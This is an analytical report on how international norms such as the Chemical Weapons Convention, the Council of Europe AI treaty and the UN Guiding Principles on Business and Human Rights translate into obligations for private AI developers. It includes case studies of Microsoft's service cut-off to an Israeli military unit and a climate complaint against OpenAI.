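# How international norms become obligations for private AI developers

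## How a norm agreed between states reaches a company

An international norm is a rule of conduct that states accept among themselves. Some norms are treaties, which bind the states that join them. Others are declarations, which record a shared intention but do not legally bind even the governments that sign them. States have adopted both for artificial intelligence, on subjects from human rights to the testing of dangerous capabilities. But the most capable AI systems are built by private companies, which do not sign treaties. A further step is therefore needed before a norm requires anything of an AI developer, meaning a company that trains AI models.

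### Why a treaty stops at the state

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds the states that are party to it, and a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. A company is not a party, so if it does what a treaty forbids, other governments take the matter up with the company's government. That state is normally responsible for its own failure to legislate, supervise or punish where it had promised to, not for the company's act.

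In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without further steps. Even then, a clause requiring each party to "adopt measures" gives a judge very little to apply against a firm. In other countries a treaty has no domestic effect until the legislature acts. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court said that the Chemical Weapons Convention creates obligations only for states and that American courts cannot enforce it without an act of Congress. The Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence also places its duties on states.

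International law rarely imposes duties directly on companies, although parts of it apply to parties other than states. Investment treaties let companies bring claims against governments, and international criminal law applies to individuals, including company directors.

### Four routes

National legislation is the most familiar way for a norm agreed between states to reach a company. Parliament turns the international commitment into a statute, a regulator oversees compliance, and courts punish breaches. The company then obeys its own country's law and may never read the treaty. The weakness is that each state writes its own version at its own speed, and some states pass no law.

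States can also agree on standards addressed to companies, such as the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and parts of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning rules that states or companies have endorsed but that no court can enforce directly. But a judge may consult a soft-law standard when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, a lender may write it into a loan contract, and a parliament may later copy it into a statute.

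Most of these standards rest on due diligence, a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports the harm it is involved in. This process mainly protects people outside the company, whereas in business the phrase usually means one-time checks that protect a buyer before a purchase. For example, a developer selling a model that sorts job applications would look for groups the model wrongly rejects, correct the fault, measure again after the next update, and publish what it found. A company can do due diligence properly and still cause harm, so compliance is hard to judge from results alone.

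Governments sometimes collect pledges from companies instead. Officials and companies agree on a list of promises, which the companies then announce, as several AI developers did at the White House in 2023. Pledges are quick to arrange and can cover matters on which no legislature has taken a position yet. But they apply only to the companies that agree to them, and a company that makes a promise in general terms has a lot of freedom to decide what it means.

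Under a licensing rule, a company must get the government's permission before it acts, whereas under ordinary legislation it acts and the regulator may object afterwards. The government can attach conditions to the permission. Licensing works only where the government controls a step that the company has to take. A company needs an export licence before a controlled item, software or technology may go to a given place, person or use. States coordinate some of these controls. For example, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods, and each member enforces the lists through its own licences. Licensing is a branch of legislation because it needs a statute behind it, but officials can usually change a licence condition much faster than parliament can change a law.

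### A complete example: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons posed a problem for states that AI also poses, because private firms make the dangerous thing, or its ingredients, for ordinary commercial reasons. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. A ban covering only armies and government arsenals would not have applied to most of the relevant equipment. States concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs its inspections.

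The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches chemical companies through laws that its member states must pass. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from an organisation that helps governments draft such laws, explains the two articles that create this duty. Article VII obliges each state to adopt the measures it needs to meet its obligations, above all penal legislation. Article VI obliges it to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. According to the OPCW's *National implementing legislation*, a checklist for lawmakers, the bans in these laws must cover "any natural and legal person", which includes companies. One ban prohibits sending the most dangerous listed chemicals abroad except to a person in another member state.

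The minimum content of the national law is fairly exact. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives seven elements, which every member needs even if it has no chemical plant to declare:

- definitions that match the treaty's
- controls on toxic and listed chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports
- a list of prohibited acts
- penalties
- criminal law that also applies to offences abroad
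- a legal basis for detailed regulations
- a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and with other states

States that do have such plants must add further measures.

India has a large chemical industry, and its government must gather data continuously, and to deadlines, from industrial units across the country, according to the stated purposes of its Chemical Weapons Convention bill, reproduced on the legal database Indian Kanoon. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, has a statute with offences, a duty to supply information and access for international inspectors. The statute's text on PacLII, a database of Pacific law, defines "Convention" to include any later amendment that becomes binding on Kiribati. An amendment that states agree in The Hague can therefore become part of Kiribati's law without a new statute once it binds the country.

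Next, a plant works out whether it makes or handles relevant chemicals in quantities above the thresholds and sends its figures to the National Authority, which compiles the country's declaration to the OPCW. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a new member to make its initial declaration within 30 days and further declarations every year. Because the state makes the declaration, the company formally deals only with its own government.

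Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and compare what they find with what the state declared. According to Diplomat Magazine, they are verifying that nobody is making or using the chemicals the treaty covers, or their precursors, for prohibited purposes. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, at short notice and at any location, when one member state suspects another of breaking the rules.

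The OPCW now carries out about 200 industry inspections a year. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports exactly 200 in 2025, in 39 states. Most were at plants that handle no chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or schedules, but whose equipment could in principle make a listed chemical.

| Type of plant | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
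| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, such as VX and ricin, with very few peaceful uses | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals of significant risk with some commercial use | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals of risk that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals above set quantities | 130 |

India (2025) told the other members that 241 inspections a year was the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic and called for a return to it. Members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in their budget decision (OPCW, 2025). By 10 March 2026 inspectors had completed 45 of the 210, a reasonable pace, but the Director-General warned that day that travel costs and poor security might keep them from finishing.

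On 23 November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and would pause operational activities in December. The figure of 210 is therefore a plan, so the 2025 count is safer to use. Even a treaty with a standing inspectorate depends on its members to fund inspections.

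The second gap is in national laws. By the end of July 2025, 166 of the OPCW's 193 members had reported adopting implementing legislation, and only 130 of those had laws covering all seven elements. The other 27 members had either adopted no legislation or not reported any, and only nine of them answered the OPCW's latest request for information. All these figures are self-reported. The treaty binds all 193 states in the same way, but a company's duties depend on where it operates, and in some countries the treaty may give it none.

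After a breach, the company or its staff face penalties under national law. The treaty's other members can also suspend its country's rights under the treaty and take a grave case to the United Nations. Neither remedy helps much if nobody notices the breach, and routine inspection begins from what a state has chosen to declare. Syria's case shows the risk of relying on declarations. In March 2026 the OPCW still listed 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations as unresolved, some of which it had first raised more than a decade earlier. Those questions concern a government's weapons programme, but inspections of commercial plants rely on declarations too.

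### A test for changed conduct

The chemical case suggests four questions to ask about any norm: whom it binds, what they must do, who can check, and what happens after a breach. For the Convention, each question has a definite answer, though the answers differ for the state and the plant. For many AI norms, at least one question has no answer, or has one in writing but not in practice. A promise to "manage risks responsibly" doesn't specify any act that an inspector could look for, and if nobody outside the company reads the reports it must write, the company is left to check itself.

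These questions describe the design of a norm. Its results need a separate grade, and three steps are enough.

The lowest grade is a statement, such as endorsing the norm, signing it, or praising it in a press release. The next is a published document or procedure, such as a testing policy or a risk report. This ranks higher because outsiders can hold the company to it, but a policy can describe what the company was already doing or what it never does. The highest grade requires an act that departs from earlier practice, such as delaying a release, admitting an outside tester the company used to refuse, or ending sales to a class of customer. Such an act counts as a verifiable conduct change if outsiders can confirm it and trace it to the norm. A norm that has produced endorsements or statements but no such change is declaratory.

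Chemical plants receive the highest grade because inspectors' records confirm that they report production figures to a government office every year and admit foreign inspectors. The grade reflects only this conduct. It is harder to establish whether the inspections have stopped anyone from making a weapon.

The grade may also understate the effect of laws and pledges that mainly hold companies to what they already do. Such a norm may stop a company from dropping a good practice, but observers would see no change in its behavior.

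### The problem of attribution

It is hard to show that a company acted because of a norm, since companies change what they do for many reasons. A large customer may insist on a safety test, lawyers may fear a lawsuit, or a competitor may have recently published something similar. Often the company had already planned the change. The problem is especially serious for pledges, because companies help draft them and have every reason to prefer promises they were going to keep anyway. A company may therefore comply fully with a pledge only because it was easy to keep.

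In a hypothetical case, forty governments sign a declaration in May urging developers to let outside experts test how useful new models are for cyberattacks. In September, a developer called Larch publishes its first outside test, and the governments count it as a success for the declaration. But Larch had hired the testers in January because a bank refused to sign a contract without them, so the test would have appeared in September even without the declaration.

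The bank's lawyers might have taken their contract clause from an early draft of the declaration. In that case, the norm did have an effect, through a customer, before it formally existed.

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a norm caused a company's practice. Dates can rule a norm out, as they nearly do for Larch, but they can seldom prove that it was the cause. Comparing companies is more useful, because if those under the norm change and similar ones outside it do not, the norm becomes the likelier explanation. This comparison is weak evidence for AI developers, since there are few of them at the frontier and they watch one another closely. Specific details can be stronger evidence. A company that adopts a filing deadline, a reporting form or a numerical threshold found only in the norm probably got it there. Giving up revenue for a practice can also be evidence, since a company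 rarely does so for a practice it was indifferent to, as can ending the practice soon after the rule ends.

Chemical plants are an easy case on most of these counts. Customers do not ask a plant to admit inspectors from The Hague, and competitors gain nothing by volunteering for inspection. A plant admits the inspectors because it is required to by a national law that exists because of the treaty.

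## The Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments negotiated it in the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU and eleven states outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

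States that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty can choose whether its detailed duties apply to most private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires member states to extend its bans to companies.

### What governments must do

States and the EU can be parties to the treaty, and most of its duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures (Council of Europe, 2024). The main duties are in Chapters II to VI. Parties must protect human rights and democratic processes wherever AI systems could interfere with them. They must also put seven principles into effect: human dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the people concerned must have enough information to contest its decisions and must be able to complain to an authority.

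Article 16, the provision closest to a developer's daily work, requires national measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks throughout a system's life. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

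The treaty has no numerical thresholds, filing dates for companies or list of offences. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, the treaty's phrase "adopt or maintain" means that a government may rely on laws it already has. The government's measures may also include guidance or industry agreements with no legal force. A government that considers its existing laws adequate could therefore ratify the treaty without changing anything.

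### Article 3 and private companies

Article 3 sets the treaty's scope. It first requires the parties to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. If a tax office hires a developer to run a model that picks returns for audit, the government must make sure that the developer's work complies with the treaty.

All other private activity is subject to a looser duty. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from it in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". When it signs or ratifies the treaty, each party must declare how it will meet this duty. It may amend its declaration at any time, and nothing in Article 3 prevents it from moving from the stricter option to the looser one.

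Suppose a developer sells private employers a model that sorts job applications. A country that has chosen to apply the treaty's chapters to private companies must have measures on risk assessment, documentation and complaints that cover this developer. If national law had a gap, a rejected applicant would normally have no claim against the developer under the treaty.

A government that has chosen other measures must still address the risks. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report allows "administrative and voluntary measures" and does not require new legislation, so a code of conduct that the developer is free to ignore might be enough. The drafters expected these countries' approaches to develop over time but set no deadline.

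Three exemptions narrow the scope further. Under one, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, so a developer's work for an intelligence agency can fall outside it. Such work must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers the same model when the developer sells it for other purposes, and it covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake.

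The treaty excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which places defence outside the organisation's scope.

The treaty exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once the developer releases a system, the system and its design must in principle comply. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that a developer uses only inside its own company.

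### Who has joined

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the convention (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They are the EU, fifteen member states of the Council of Europe and five other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. China has not signed. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

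The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count toward those three. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more governments had ratified it the day after that count, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

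Only three signatories have made a declaration about private actors. Norway and the EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The remaining eighteen signatories, including the United States, can wait until they ratify the treaty to make a declaration.

The EU's declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, so it includes a developer headquartered in California that sells there. The EU says it will carry out the treaty through its AI Act, a regulation it adopted in 2024, and that other EU law may contribute. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

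This choice makes the treaty's effect on developers in the EU very hard to identify. The AI Act already applied to them and would apply without the treaty, so changes they make to comply with the Act can't be credited to the treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the negotiations, reports that EU officials knew during the talks that compliance with the Act would satisfy the treaty. The treaty might matter later if the EU wanted to weaken the Act and doing so would conflict with its treaty obligations, but the EU could then amend its declaration or leave the treaty at a few months' notice.

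### Why negotiators left the choice open

Whether to cover private companies was one of the most disputed questions in the talks. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. By early 2024 the talks had stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump.

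Hoxtell found that American negotiators insisted the United States could sign only with an opt-in. Congress had passed no general law on AI companies, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators did not want to make commitments that the administration had no power to carry out. In return for accepting the opt-in, the European Commission secured a rule that each party must declare its choice.

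Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in, which is accurate for the detailed duties. A party that does not opt in still has a binding duty to address private-sector risks, but almost any measure might satisfy it.

Critics objected to the treaty's separate approach for companies before the text was final. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, said unanimously that this approach "creates a significant loophole", since private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify. A coalition including the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. Some campaigners warned that the treaty would be little more than symbolic.

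The negotiators replied that a strict treaty with few members would achieve less than a flexible one with many. Germany, France and Spain were among the EU governments that put broad participation first. They gave up little, because the AI Act would bind companies in their countries anyway. The Americans also conceded on national security uses. They had wanted the treaty to cover these, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on them, but the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree.

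The reply has proved half right so far, since all five governments that had threatened to stay out signed, but none had ratified by late October 2026, more than two years after the treaty opened for signature. A signature alone does not oblige a government to carry out a treaty. If the United States ratified, the treaty would at least bind its public agencies and the developers working for them, except in security and defence work, whereas a stricter treaty that the United States refused to join would have bound neither.

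Companies seem to have expected little from the treaty. Meta, Microsoft and IBM, among others, took part in the negotiations, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 working draft. According to Hoxtell, American companies saw that the treaty would not regulate them directly, while EU-based companies already expected to have to follow the AI Act.

### Reports and oversight

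Once the treaty is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties, with no fixed timetable. Each member must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private actors. The Conference decides the format of these reports. It can also make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty.

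Developers do not report to the Conference, and the treaty has no equivalent of the inspectors who visit chemical plants. Checking companies is left to each party, which must set up or name at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. That body could be strong if the government gives it strong laws to enforce, but it may have little to enforce against private companies if the government relies on voluntary measures for them.

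The treaty itself sets no penalties for companies. Parties to the treaty settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. Their first reports are due only after the treaty takes effect, so the deadline cannot fall before 2029.

### The HUDERIA method

The treaty requires parties to provide for risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. The Council of Europe has written one, HUDERIA, for judging how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both public bodies and companies can use it. According to the Council of Europe's overview, *HUDERIA*, the method is not legally binding, and parties may adapt it or use only parts of it. The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and more detailed materials for its first stage a year later.

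That first stage is a context-based risk analysis. The user looks at what the system is for, how its makers built it and where it will operate, maps the harm it might do, and decides whether it is risky enough to need the full process. In the next stage, the user consults people the system may affect. The user then assesses each harm by its scale, scope, likelihood and reversibility, and writes a plan to reduce the harm and, where appropriate, give those affected a remedy. The user repeats the assessment as the system or its setting changes.

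For example, a company making a tool that fills in doctors' reports might notice at the first stage that a wrong entry could change a patient's treatment. It would ask doctors and patients about such errors, then estimate how many people they could affect and whether the harm would be permanent. Its plan might require a doctor to approve every report.

*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes a Ukrainian pilot in 2024 and 2025 that included a tool of this kind. The other products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app, a career-planning system and a platform for analysing open-source intelligence. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation gave each participating company a mentor with a legal focus to help it through the method. Participants asked for basic human rights training, more examples of how severe a given harm is, and a way to check compliance with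 the EU's AI Act at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme in which companies can test their systems with expert support.

Companies that build AI products have therefore used the method, but this is weak evidence that they changed their conduct. Leslie's university helped to develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister, so neither is disinterested. They write that the process influenced design decisions, but they identify no product that a company altered or withdrew. The pilot also depended on a ministry offering free help to startups, which is quite different from a large developer submitting to an assessment it would prefer to avoid.

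The Council of Europe has been trying to interest the wider industry. In June 2025 it created the HUDERIA Platform, a forum for people who build and deploy AI. Participating companies asked for regular workshops, tools and practical guides, according to a speech published by the Council of Europe (2025). A second meeting, in February 2026, discussed an online tool and a study of what companies need (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, 2026). Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which bars them from revealing who attended or who said what. In October the Council of Europe (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

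No company appears to have published a HUDERIA assessment of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A company may have done one privately, since users of the method don't have to publish their results, but outsiders could not confirm it. For frontier developers, the treaty remains only a statement of principles.

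## The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on what governments and companies should do about the harm businesses do to people. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, endorsed them unanimously in June 2011. They apply to every company in every country, so they covered AI developers from the start, but they are not legally binding.

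An earlier UN draft would have given companies the same range of human rights duties that states accept in treaties. According to *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), it deeply divided companies and campaigners and won little support from governments. In 2005, the UN appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to start again. His team held 47 international consultations, and ten companies tested the due diligence provisions internally. The resulting text expressly creates no new obligations under international law.

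### Three pillars

The first pillar is the state's existing duty under human rights law to protect people from abuse by companies. A state must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse within its territory or jurisdiction.

The state duty to protect human rights is weak across borders. As Ruggie explained, human rights law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad. If police in another country use a Californian developer's model to track dissidents, the United States may have no duty to regulate the developer's part in it.

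The second pillar is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. Ruggie based this responsibility on what society expects of business, so it applies even where national law does not address an issue or the government does not enforce the law.

Access to remedy is the third pillar. People harmed by a company should be able to go to a court, another public body such as an OECD National Contact Point, or the company's own complaints procedure.

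### Due diligence in practice

Principles 17 to 21 describe human rights due diligence. Suppose a developer called Alder sells a model that transcribes and summarises speech. An interior ministry wants to buy it, supposedly for a public helpline, but some of its officials intend to use it to search journalists' intercepted phone calls.

Principle 17 sets out the whole process. Alder should start it as early as possible, ideally before signing the contract, and continue for as long as the risk lasts.

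Under Principle 18, Alder should use internal or outside human rights expertise for the assessment and consult people who might be affected. It would ask the ministry whose speech the model will process and whether judges supervise interception in that country. It should also talk to a journalists' union, because the ministry has no reason to volunteer this information. If Alder has too many customers to examine at once, it should start with the most severe risks.

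Under Principle 19, Alder should act on the assessment, which requires someone with the authority and budget to change the deal. Alder might refuse the contract, remove the feature that identifies speakers, or insist on a clause that lets it suspend the service.

Under Principle 20, Alder should track whether its precautions work, using suitable indicators and feedback from outside the company. A helpline that suddenly transcribes a hundred times as much audio as it receives in calls would be a warning sign. However, many technology companies promise not to look at their customers' content, so Alder may see the volume of audio but not what is in it.

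Under Principle 21, Alder should be ready to explain how it deals with its effects on human rights, and should report formally if the risks are severe. The report should contain enough information for outsiders to judge Alder's response, but it need not include the full assessment, and Alder can withhold details that would endanger people or reveal legitimate commercial secrets. In practice, this lets a company disclose very little.

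The OECD later arranged the same process into six steps. It added a policy commitment at the start and remedy at the end, both of which the Guiding Principles cover separately.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What Alder should do about the surveillance depends on its part in it.

| Involvement | Alder's part | What Alder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own staff search customers' recordings and pass journalists' names to the police | Stop, and provide a remedy |
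| Contributing | Its engineers adapt the model to pick out journalists' voices for the ministry | Stop its own part, press the ministry to stop the rest, and help provide a remedy |
| Directly linked | The ministry buys the standard model for a helpline and secretly uses it on intercepted calls | Press the ministry to stop, and consider ending the contract |

Leverage is the power to change what the ministry does. Alder has some if its model is hard for the ministry to replace, and it could gain more by acting with other suppliers. If Alder has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider leaving, after weighing whether its departure would harm people, such as callers who depend on the helpline.

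The boundary between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it is the hardest to draw. Companies have an interest in where it falls because a company is expected to help provide a remedy if it contributes to the harm, but not if it is only linked to it. A company can also go from being linked to contributing without changing what it does. If a newspaper exposes the ministry's surveillance and Alder keeps renewing the contract, Alder will find it much harder to claim that it is only linked to the surveillance.

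Alder's own government might also be the customer, or might want the service to continue. Principle 3 asks states to ensure that their laws enable companies to respect human rights and do not constrain them from doing so. Punishing Alder for cutting off a surveillance customer would be hard to reconcile with that principle, but Alder could not rely on the Principles alone as a defence in court.

### What the UN asked of generative AI developers

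The UN human rights office's B-Tech project works out how the Principles apply to technology companies. In September 2023, B-Tech said that human rights must be the basis for developing, deploying and regulating generative AI. It offered the Principles as the framework for responsible conduct, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023).

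B-Tech also published three papers: one on developing and deploying generative AI responsibly, one classifying the harm it can do to human rights, and one on what companies were already doing. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the companies they concern include those that supply AI knowledge and resources, those involved in a system's life cycle, and those that use or operate the system. A developer therefore cannot treat misuse as solely its customer's problem. B-Tech asked governments to combine regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements.

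These papers have no more legal force than the Principles, and it is hard to trace a developer's conduct to them.

Some large developers publish human rights policies or reports. Meta adopted a corporate human rights policy in 2021. Microsoft publishes a human rights transparency report, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes the company's due diligence as a continuous cycle in line with the Principles. Published assessments of particular AI products are harder to find. In an early example, the consultancy BSR published a summary in 2019 of its assessment of a Google tool that recognises celebrities' faces.

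These documents belong to the middle grade of evidence. To reach the highest grade, a company would have to give something up.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025, Microsoft, which publicly endorses the Principles, withdrew some services from a unit of the Israeli military. This is the strongest candidate for a real change in conduct under the Principles. Microsoft trains AI models, but it acted here mainly as a cloud provider, so the case is only indirect evidence of how a model developer would behave.

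Employees and the public had raised concerns for months about press reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology in Gaza. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review. Its staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's Azure cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

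On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), sources in the unit said the authorities had used the data to identify bombing targets in Gaza. Nine days after the article, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

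Microsoft announced the cut-off on 25 September, before that review was complete. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had searched Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

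Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and neither the military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

Press reporting best explains the cut-off. Microsoft had already looked into the matter and found nothing wrong, and it looked again because the Guardian published a specific allegation. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of the company's privacy commitments to customers. Without the report, Microsoft would probably have kept relying on its finding from May.

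The effect of staff pressure is harder to judge. Microsoft cited employees' concerns when it explained the first review. Workers, former employees and activists also set up an encampment at its headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The encampment took place in the second half of August 2025, after the second review had begun, so it cannot explain the decision to investigate, though it may have affected what Microsoft did with the findings. A dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to products over mass surveillance in Gaza* (2025). Smith addressed his announcement to the staff and acknowledged that many of them cared about the issue.

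There is less evidence that the Principles caused Microsoft's response. Smith did not mention them and relied instead on the company's commitment to privacy and its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft did roughly what Principle 19 recommends for a company that discovers a link to abuse, but a company protecting its reputation might have done the same. Microsoft's earlier commitments may still have helped, because they gave critics a standard to quote and made it awkward for the company to dismiss the critics.

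The second review also came late, since due diligence is supposed to find risks before the press reports them. In conflict zones, companies should investigate more thoroughly than usual, a practice known as heightened due diligence. Human Rights Watch argued that years of reports about the Israeli occupation gave Microsoft ample reason to do this, and said the company had never disclosed whether it had. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, which also covers Anthropic and Palantir, likewise judges technology companies by whether they follow the Principles and their recommendations for conflict zones, and does not consider the ability to pay for a good legal defence enough.

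Comparing Microsoft with other companies does not strengthen the case for the Principles. Google and Amazon have also made public human rights promises. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both to ask how they were keeping those promises. After Microsoft's cut-off, EFF reported that neither had given a substantive answer and that Amazon had not acknowledged the request. All three companies had made commitments, but Microsoft acted after a newspaper had described how a particular unit was using one of its products.

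Microsoft's cut-off was a concrete action that departed from its earlier practice. According to Human Rights Watch, the company had not previously indicated publicly that it set any limits on its business with the Israeli authorities. Outsiders can only partly confirm the change because Smith did not name the subscriptions involved. The link between the cut-off and the Principles is too weak to count it as a verifiable change in conduct caused by the Principles.

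Microsoft's next steps show the Principles' influence more clearly. In June 2026 it announced that the inquiry was over and that it would strengthen the reviews it carries out before signing national security contracts. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that it also promised to improve "the effectiveness of our human rights due diligence". The term "human rights due diligence" comes from the Principles. Microsoft also announced a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It said its factual findings had not changed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*.

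Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether these procedures have stopped a contract. A month earlier, EFF, Amnesty International and other groups had asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation and to suspend business relationships linked to serious abuses. In August, the organisers of the encampment said Microsoft still needed to cut its ties to the Israeli military.

### The complaint about OpenAI's emissions

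On 3 December 2026, ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, and Leitmotiv, a European think tank, tried to apply the Principles to a different kind of harm. They filed a complaint about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions with the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, independent experts whom the Council appoints to interpret and promote human rights law.

The complainants allege that OpenAI's business contributes to climate change and so affects the rights to life, food, water, health and housing, among others. They also say the company has published neither a clear plan to reduce its emissions nor any information on how those emissions affect human rights (Leitmotiv, *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact*, 2026). They want the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities and what it must tell the public (Woollacott, *Lawyers challenge OpenAI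 with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council*, 2026).

Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activities could release an additional 115.78 million metric tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030. That is about 127.6 million US short tons, so a figure of 127 million "tonnes" is probably the same estimate in the wrong unit. The method is in the complaint's modelling section. Any such projection depends heavily on how much computing power OpenAI will use and how power companies will generate the electricity, both of which could change a lot by 2030.

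The complainants say the total exceeds the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland, but that total covers five years of OpenAI's emissions. Spread evenly, the estimate is about 23 million tonnes a year, which is still large for one company.

The Principles are harder to apply to these emissions than to surveillance. Alder's engineers could identify the journalists whose calls the ministry searched, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular data centre. OpenAI also uses data centres that its partners run, on electricity that other companies generate. The complainants argue that OpenAI contributes to the harm, while the company could argue that it is at most linked to the harm.

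Local pollution is easier to assess. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI Training, Data Centers, and the Right to a Healthy Environment* applies the Principles to a data centre that the AI developer xAI built in Memphis. It argues that due diligence in such a project should start as early as possible and cover the management of gas emissions. The people at risk live near the data centre, so the company can consult them.

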